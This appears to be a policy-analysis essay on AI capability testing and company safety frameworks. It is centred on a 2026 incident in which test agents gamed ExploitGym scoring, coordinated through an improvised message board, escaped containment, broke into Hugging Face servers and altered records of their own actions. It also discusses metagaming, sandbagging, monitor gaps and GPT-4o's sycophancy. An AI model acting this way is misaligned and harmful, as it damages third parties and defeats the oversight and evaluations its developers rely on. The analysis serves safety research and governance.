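Another option, which takes little extra work because the tests already exist, is to combine the results of many tests into one number and investigate when it rises sharply, much as hospitals add up scores for a patient's vital signs. The researcher writing for METR notes that many benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated across fields. If so, abilities tend to improve together, as in the four-step example, and one score could reflect much of the change.

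Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, to look for unusually fast progress. Mythos Preview scored above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up its research, but it had to rely on other evidence because the score does not show what caused the rise. Anthropic called such trends "highly noisy and backward-looking".

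Averages also hide bottlenecks. Suppose a project succeeds only if four independent steps all succeed. With one model's help, each step has a 70% chance of success. With another's, two steps are certain to succeed, one has a 75% chance and one has a 5% chance. Both models average 70%, but the project succeeds 24% of the time with the first and less than 4% of the time with the second, because great strength at one step can't make up for near-certain failure at another.

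### Risk models that multiply the steps

Risk models deal with bottlenecks by following the project step by step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method from the research group SaferAI, which the group used for its nine cyberattack scenarios. For each scenario, researchers estimate four quantities and multiply them:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

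Small increases multiply here too. If AI raised each of the four factors by 40%, the expected damage would nearly quadruple, even though the chance of success would rise only modestly. The researchers break that chance down into steps and account for correlation by asking experts how likely each step is given that the attacker has completed the previous one. In the earlier example with skilled and unskilled groups, those that get past the first step are mostly skilled, so the chances at the four steps are 50%, 68%, 76.5% and 79.1%. Their product is 20.6%, the correct answer. The estimates also show which step holds attackers back most, and therefore where a better test or safeguard would be most useful.

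The estimates take a lot of work. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had experts assess only one step of a six-step attack. For a full ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, and modelling one such scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, and the researchers used a language model playing the role of various experts to make the estimates for all nine scenarios.

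The results suggested that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the scenario that both humans and the language model assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Errors compound when estimates are multiplied, so an expert who overestimates each of ten factors by 20% will end up with a total about six times too high. The risk models are more useful for finding bottlenecks and points of disagreement than for deciding whether a system is safe. For simplicity, the researchers also assumed that any route to harm they had not modelled had no chance of success.

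### Narrowing down the combinations

A common objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Twenty capabilities can form 190 pairs and more than a million sets of all sizes, not counting combinations with other companies' models or tools. Groups of agents are even harder to test. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that testers must repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Agents and the links between them may also change after the test.

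One reply is that most combinations pose little danger, and developers can use a threat model to identify the ones that do. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They kept those that were realistic, historically common or likely to benefit from AI, and the applied study ended up with nine scenarios. For each scenario, a developer knows which abilities an attacker would need and can test them together. To account for other companies' models, it could also test its own model in combination with the strongest open model, and repeat the test when a better open model appears.

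This makes the problem manageable, but SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks and could miss, for example, an AI agent using a new method against a new kind of target. They argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for ordinary cybercrime, where most of the damage comes from frequent attacks. The argument is much less reassuring for catastrophes, because a single unfamiliar combination could do more harm than all the familiar ones together.

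## Settings and adversaries that tests do not represent

Even when developers test the right combination of abilities, they choose the test conditions. The harm a model can cause also depends on what it is connected to, where it runs and who uses it. OpenAI, for example, announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A developer can measure an ability correctly and still misjudge the danger, because the model may later run under different conditions or someone may get more out of it than the testers did.

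### Facts outside the model

The instructions and software around a model can greatly change how it behaves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment on how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when staff ran the same model with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software.

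How often people use a model matters because even rare harms add up. Suppose one use in ten million leads to serious harm. A model used a million times a year would probably cause no such harm in that year, but one used ten billion times would cause about a thousand cases. A threshold based only on what the model can do would be the same for both.

Developers use models internally before any release, and this can give a model access to source code, computing clusters and the weights of other models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, run it without monitoring, and keep it after the developer discovers a problem.

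The danger from a model's abilities also depends on how well other people can respond. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. If that is right, a hacking ability that is tolerable now could become more dangerous when the window closes, even if the model stays the same. It could also become less dangerous if defenders use the time to repair their software.

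Current thresholds reflect only some of these facts. Anthropic's category of misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings comes closest, because it includes a model's extensive access inside an organisation as part of the danger. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, which covers internal use, but only for the most capable models. EU rules also require OpenAI to revise its report on a model if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI's High and Critical levels do not depend on how many people use a model or how well defenders are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both take account of their competitors, but mostly as a reason to relax their own requirements.

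### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident began as an ordinary capability test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, to learn how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the protections that its public products have. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

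The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident, and some of these may have no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and then a way out of the test environment. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

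OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The report also shows that many warning signs preceded the attack.

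| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
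| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and, with Hugging Face's help, linked the two break-ins |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI staff connected the two intrusions only because the stolen credentials they found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

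On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a tool raised an alert, and people traced it to the right test. They also learned that the agents were communicating through an improvised message board. The indicator had worked, but the decision that followed was a failure. One likely reason is that a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so staff could easily have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. When the outage came a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

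The public knows less about these decisions than about the agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but almost everything it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. The account of why the run continued on 27 June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which has conceded that "some early signals" should have led to an earlier response.

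### Why the monitors were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped, which read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of trouble. Before the incident, they covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which OpenAI considered the riskiest uses, but they did not cover these tests. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

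That explanation shows that the procedure was circular. OpenAI was running the test to find out how capable the model was, but it used its existing estimate of the model's capability to decide how closely to watch the test. If that estimate was too low, the protection would be too weak in the cases where the test mattered most. It would be safer to assume during a test that the model has the ability being tested.

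OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had used this one to improve its monitoring for the same kinds of behaviour.

The Preparedness Framework considered internal risks, but its clearest requirement for safeguards during development applied only at the Critical level, where OpenAI had not placed any model. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the prominence that version 2 gave to misaligned models inside the company but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

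Perhaps the incident should have counted as reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw it as a sign that the company's models had reached that level. The threshold includes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, and OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra, a later model, its first to reach the Critical level. This attack took hundreds of agents that shared discoveries, so one could defend OpenAI's classification by saying that the threshold describes what a single model can do. That would be little reassurance, since anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many.

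### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights. It then isolated its test environments more strictly, reduced their internet access, and began using its own models to attack those environments to find weaknesses. It also changed its training so that models learn to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

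OpenAI must now monitor any training or testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. The monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

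An hour is still a long time for a large group of agents, which exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average during the attack period. OpenAI has since shortened part of the process. In November it announced that training takes place without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model online, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The automatic stop means that a tired or doubtful person doesn't have to make the decision, but it covers only one easily recognised event. In all other cases, someone still has to decide to give the instruction.

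OpenAI also promised clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules address the failures of May and June more directly than better isolation does. In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards on site.

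The framework itself has changed more slowly. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise it to cover safeguards in both training and deployment, and to reflect the environments in which its future models operate. That would make facts outside the model part of the framework. Since then, OpenAI has published guidelines for safety documentation during training, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, has set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Neither is a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Version 2, last updated in April 2025, still appeared to be the latest in early December 2026.

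### What testers find and what attackers achieve

A test before release lasts days or weeks, but a determined user can keep trying for as long as the model is available, learning from each failure, exchanging methods with others and using better tools as they appear. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what such a user could eventually get it to do. METR found that developers' policies commonly include an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities, but it is hard to know how far developers have succeeded.

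A high refusal rate offers little protection against someone who has time to keep trying. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of one set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse. If each of a user's attempts independently had that chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would do so 59% of the time in ten attempts (1 − 0.915¹⁰) and 83% of the time in twenty. Real attempts are not independent. Persistence is less useful if the model will always refuse the request, but a skilled attacker also learns which approaches come close. Astra has safeguards besides refusal, so these figures do not show how often an attack would succeed.

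Each available measurement covers part of the gap. In the 2026 study of fraud and cybercrime, splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks raised Claude Sonnet 4's average score for usable help by about 60%. Testers who only asked for the whole project would have missed that increase. OpenAI's hundredfold difference is larger, but it is a difference in how often a model attacked infrastructure in two settings. It measures the model's tendency to attack, which can change a great deal while its ability stays the same.

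In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI meant to measure what agents could do alone, but METR found that agents working together reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. This was partly because some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gain information for the others. OpenAI also found that the agents behind most of the activity used an extremely large amount of reasoning. A test that limits cooperation or reasoning time may therefore give a score well below what a patient attacker with enough computing power could achieve.

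None of these figures compares testers with skilled users who have spent months on the same model, the comparison a safety threshold requires. The gap also varies with the user. For an unskilled user, a test can overstate what the model makes possible, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. A developer that applied one correction to every threat model would therefore overestimate some dangers and underestimate others.

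### Tests that people and models adapt to

A test also loses value when someone learns how it works. After leaving their environment, some of the agents in the July incident found the published paper and code for ExploitGym. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers and stop, because they expected the scoring system to check how they got them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the answers would have passed. OpenAI could have recorded high scores that did not show the skill the test was meant to measure.

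People also have reasons to adapt to tests. An attacker who knows which requests a developer tests can try others. A developer whose release depends on a particular test can improve the score without reducing the danger, much as banks can adjust to a published stress test. Secret and frequently changing tests make this harder, but outsiders can't easily judge a test they can't see. One compromise would be to publish the method and past questions while an independent evaluator keeps the current questions private.

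The model itself may adapt to the tests. In the July incident, agents discussed in detail in their written reasoning how OpenAI would score them, and some looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for this kind of reasoning about training or testing. A week after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings about the model's awareness of being evaluated.

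This is stronger evidence that models can recognise tests than that they deliberately underperform on them. The agents in the incident cheated to get a pass mark, which would have made them look more capable. A model could use the same understanding of a test to underperform and seem harmless. Such sandbagging could make the results for every Tracked Category misleading, but OpenAI sets no threshold for it.

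### Safety margins

Developers can allow for the elicitation gap by acting before a test result reaches the dangerous level. The calculation is simple if they know the size of the gap:

score at which to act = dangerous score ÷ elicitation factor

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and the developer estimates that determined users achieve 1.5 times as much as testers do. The developer should then act when testers record 40%. But if the true factor is 2, users will already be able to complete 80% of the tasks by then. A developer can protect itself by choosing a larger margin, but this will cause more false alarms and delay.

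Besides poor elicitation, the margin has to cover capability gains between tests. Safeguards take time to build, and the next model may be much more capable, so a developer that tests only finished models could go from comfortably below the threshold to well above it between two tests. OpenAI used a margin without a number when it acted on Astra because it "cannot rule out" a Critical capability. That approach lets experts consider evidence that a formula would leave out, but it also leaves room for a company to become more confident about ruling out dangerous capabilities as a release date approaches.

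No margin on the ExploitGym score would have prevented the July incident, because it happened while OpenAI was still running the test that would produce the score. A margin can correct for a score that is too low, but not for a model running in the wrong place with too little protection, or for a danger unrelated to the score.

### Testing again after release

Repeated testing lets developers include new tools and methods that users have discovered. Blockport reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes the model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. The rule about integrations is more useful than the six-month schedule, because connecting a model to a bank's payment system or a laboratory's equipment can change the risk within a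 day, and the people who make the connection know when they have done it.

Six months is a long interval at the current pace. Eight weeks passed between the internal team's first observations in May and OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two scheduled reviews. Retesting after release also misses models that a company uses only internally, unless the company applies the same schedule to them. If retesting reveals a danger in a model with published weights, the developer can warn people but can't recall the model.

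### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence means collecting evidence of what attackers are doing and sharing it with others who can use it. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across its users' accounts, study reports of attacks elsewhere and work with victims to compare technical traces. This helps with the elicitation gap because real attackers reveal methods that testers did not think of.

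The July investigation shows that sharing evidence helps investigators and that sharing it late slows them down. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. When they compared the stolen credentials, they found that they were probably investigating the same attack, and further traces in Hugging Face's records supported the connection. They made this discovery four days after Hugging Face's announcement, although they had been in contact since the second day. At first, OpenAI was asking whether it had been a victim.

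Intelligence of this kind covers only attacks that someone has noticed. It provides much less information about people running an open model on their own computers, and about capable states that try to hide or disguise their activities. A lack of reported attacks may also mean only that attackers have not yet built the model into their operations. For a biological weapon, waiting for evidence of successful use would defeat the purpose of a safety framework.

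### Incidents as triggers

The remaining option is to make certain incidents trigger a pause, an investigation or a new risk rating, regardless of test scores. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this for severe monitoring alerts. OpenAI's September guidelines also include investigations of misalignment incidents in the safety documentation it wants before large training runs continue. Unlike a capability threshold, an incident trigger can respond to a failure that nobody predicted, because people only need to recognise that something has gone wrong, without first knowing which category it belongs to.

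One company's incident can also prompt action at another, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own three break-ins. In the weeks after the attack, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If a rule had required every developer to check for similar events after a serious report, developers would probably have found some of these cases earlier than they did through their own indicators.

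Such a trigger works only if people classify the event correctly. At OpenAI, staff saw unauthorised internet access in May and traced the alert in June, but neither event led to a response strong enough to prevent the attack. A better rule would list a few observable facts that count as an incident without further judgement, such as an agent reaching the internet when its test forbids it. That rule would have required action in late May. It would still miss unfamiliar kinds of harmful events, and if the first incident is an irreversible catastrophe, even a perfect response would come too late. Near misses therefore matter more than completed attacks, though they are easier to dismiss.

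Companies may hesitate to report what they find. By the time the technical report appeared, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. METR acknowledged that it wrote its own account aware that a harsh investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said this affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stood by its conclusions. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring reports from every developer and penalising concealment more heavily than prompt disclosure.

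## Judgement clauses in AI safety frameworks

When a concern does not match any test or threshold, someone has to decide whether to act on it. The staff who traced OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 to a running test faced this decision and let the test continue.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published few judgement clauses for risks that their thresholds do not measure. Most of their writing on judgement covers how to decide whether a model has crossed a listed threshold, or when to relax the rules because a competitor has released something dangerous. Anthropic also reserves the right to be more cautious than its policy requires, but does not oblige anyone to use that right.

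### Judgement inside a threshold

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has reached the High or Critical level, it can weigh any evidence, including evidence that a test was badly designed, so it can discount a reassuring score from a weak test. But the group has little independence. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair and makes the final decision. OpenAI says its leaders can also decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". A member who thinks a model is dangerous can therefore argue against its release but cannot block it, though the board can reverse a decision.

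Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research leaves even more to judgement. The company treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also treats the threshold as met if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as a doubling in the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years' progress happens in one. It compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in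 a year. One and a half times the normal rate would produce a 27-fold gain, which would not meet the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not meet it either, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic's staff therefore have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. They also have to judge whether automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of the increase, and whether the trend is likely to lead to still faster progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI were offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

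The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not because of what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

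METR's estimate is close to the doubling in the policy, but it covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. Anthropic could have used that difference to argue that it had not yet met the threshold. It instead acted on what it expected, which was more cautious and made sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of a process that could speed itself up. The decision may still have come late, since METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

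Meeting the threshold requires an outside reviewer to examine any Risk Report on such models that has significant redactions, and it activates some commitments about competitors, but it did not oblige Anthropic to pause. A company can more easily admit that it has met a threshold when the admission does not stop its work. This is a point in favour of mild triggers, but it also makes the November decision weak evidence of how Anthropic would judge a threshold that required a halt.

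Anthropic had dealt with a similar doubt differently in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. Crossing it would have required a written case about the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic was not confident enough to rely on that judgement alone, so it published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a good way to handle a borderline case when the extra work is manageable, because the work can begin before people agree on whether the model crossed the threshold.

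These provisions let people interpret the evidence about a listed risk more freely, but none of them lets people add new risks to the list, so they do not help with a danger that has no threshold.

### Freedom to be more cautious

Anthropic's general statement about caution, in an appendix on competitors, is that its commitments do not prevent it from "taking cautionary action", such as declining to train or release a model, in other circumstances. It also says it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic added this to the policy on 2 April 2026, after readers found the previous version unclear, and said it had always had this freedom.

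The statement allows action but does not require it. Anthropic does not specify who should raise a concern, how much evidence they need or who reviews a decision to proceed. A company can already choose to withhold its own product, so the statement adds little to its powers. It may help an employee who argues for a pause, because they can cite it as published policy.

Anthropic's staff have a better opportunity to raise an unlisted danger when the company prepares a Risk Report, which it does every three to six months. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic also asks for internal feedback on gaps in the analysis. That feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who together make the final decision. They then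 share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. An employee with a concern might have to wait months for the next report.

Staff at both companies can also report suspected breaches of the rules. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect people from retaliation and gives its board quarterly updates. These channels do not clearly cover a danger that the policy leaves out, because ignoring such a danger does not breach the policy. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same limitation, because the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

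OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no comparable statement about caution, though it does not prevent the company from holding a model back. The nearest provision is a fast track for a risk of severe harm that develops quickly, for example because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The Safety Advisory Group then handles the report urgently, and its chair works with OpenAI's leaders on an immediate response. The fast track could cover an unlisted danger, but only one on the very large scale that the framework counts as severe. The framework does not specify who can demand the fast track.

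OpenAI made a stronger promise outside the framework. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a blog post about a failed update to ChatGPT, commits the company to blocking launches over problems such as deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact) or an unsuitable personality. OpenAI would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when other measures looked good. This comes closest to a judgement clause, because it requires action without demanding a test score. But OpenAI did not say who would decide or how strong a signal they would need. A promise in a blog post is also easier to forget than one in a policy that the company must review every year.

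Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 commits the company to pausing development and deployment if, while applying the framework, it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. This is firmer than Anthropic's wording because it requires Microsoft to act, and it is not limited to listed categories of risk. However, it is of little use unless someone at Microsoft is responsible for looking for such risks and has the authority to declare one.

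### Permission to relax the rules

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet the three conditions about public acknowledgement, overall risk and staying more protective than the rival. It also promises to share information to support its claim that its safeguards are more protective.

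Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have already released. The reasoning is that a model adds less danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this assessment, so a rival's release could make safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had relaxed anything.

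Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave up its promise to pause, deals with the same problem by requiring more people to approve the decision. Its current policy lets it go ahead when risk across the industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

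OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its standards, at least in principle, because it must remain safer than the rival it is reacting to. Anthropic's rules mainly specify who must agree and what the company must disclose, and they are more likely than OpenAI's to bring in someone who is not responsible for the product. A company could easily adopt both sets of rules.

Some of Anthropic's commitments about competitors lead to more caution. They apply to models that have met the automated-research threshold:

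- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

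Both commitments depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often lack this information and will have to use its best judgement. It is also unlikely to have clear evidence of a lead while OpenAI is releasing models of similar ability every few months. A single careless competitor would stop the second commitment from applying. Anthropic has therefore promised to be strict mainly where strictness would put it at little disadvantage.

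Other developers have made similar allowances. In its February 2025 framework, which it has since revised several times, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In a framework from the same month, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Under that test, a capability might no longer count as dangerous once attackers could get it elsewhere, and Meta would not need a separate clause about competitors.

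Companies have good reason to write more about relaxing their rules than about doing more than the rules require. They can be more careful at any time, but a promise means little if they can break it whenever a competitor does. But this leaves the clauses more detailed about decisions that favour release than about concerns that might prevent it.

| Clause | Who decides | Evidence | Allowed or required | Who reviews |
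|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: whether a model has crossed a threshold | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Test scores and anything else relevant | Safeguards required if it has | Board |
| OpenAI: blocking a launch over a model's behaviour | Unspecified | Proxy measures or qualitative signals | Required | Unspecified |
| OpenAI: lower safeguards after a rival's release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Rigorous confirmation | Allowed on three conditions | Board, with public disclosure |
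| Anthropic: automated-research threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Observed or expected progress | Outside review required if the Risk Report has significant redactions | Board, trust and outside reviewer |
| Anthropic: more caution than the policy requires | Unspecified | Unspecified | Allowed | Unspecified |
| Anthropic: going ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks | Chief executive, officer, board and trust | Comparison with competitors | Allowed, with published reasons | Board and trust |

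### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

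The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the update. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The harm was also far below the severity standard in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier.

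OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Like the ratings, the user trial measured what people liked in the moment, so a model that training had made sycophantic was likely to do well in it.

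The only warning before the launch came from expert testers, who talk to each new model to get a feel for how it behaves. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these comments alone, but launched it because the users in the trial had responded well. It did not name the people who made that decision, which it described a week after the launch as "the wrong call".

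If OpenAI had listened to its testers, it would have spared its users several days with a model that could encourage bad decisions, in exchange for a later update. But OpenAI wrote about this case because the testers turned out to be right. People who try every new model probably feel uneasy about some that never cause trouble, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the testers' warnings are right, or how many good updates OpenAI would lose by always following them.

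OpenAI could also have investigated the testers' concerns before deciding whether to launch. A vague worry from several experienced people is a good reason to spend a few days looking for the cause. The testers could have gone through examples together, and staff could then have written a quick test for whatever the examples had in common. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly.

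### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier models, and could complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software, a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The policy had no cyber threshold, and Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations two months earlier.

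Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the people who made this decision could rely on measurements. They used their judgement to treat those measurements as a reason to restrict the model, although no trigger required it. As far as cyber risk was concerned, Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone and still complied with its policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive presumably made the decision, because the policy makes the officer responsible for approving relevant release decisions and gives both of them the final say on Risk Reports.

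It is harder to tell how much damage that would have done. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The restriction probably gave defenders a useful head start of some months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

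One reading of the case is that discretion worked. Nobody can list every danger in advance, and Anthropic responded to one that its list left out. It kept the model from most potential attackers while giving it to people who could use it for defence, and a fixed rule might have been less precise. Having a threshold also does not guarantee a longer delay. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and it released Astra to the public 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level.

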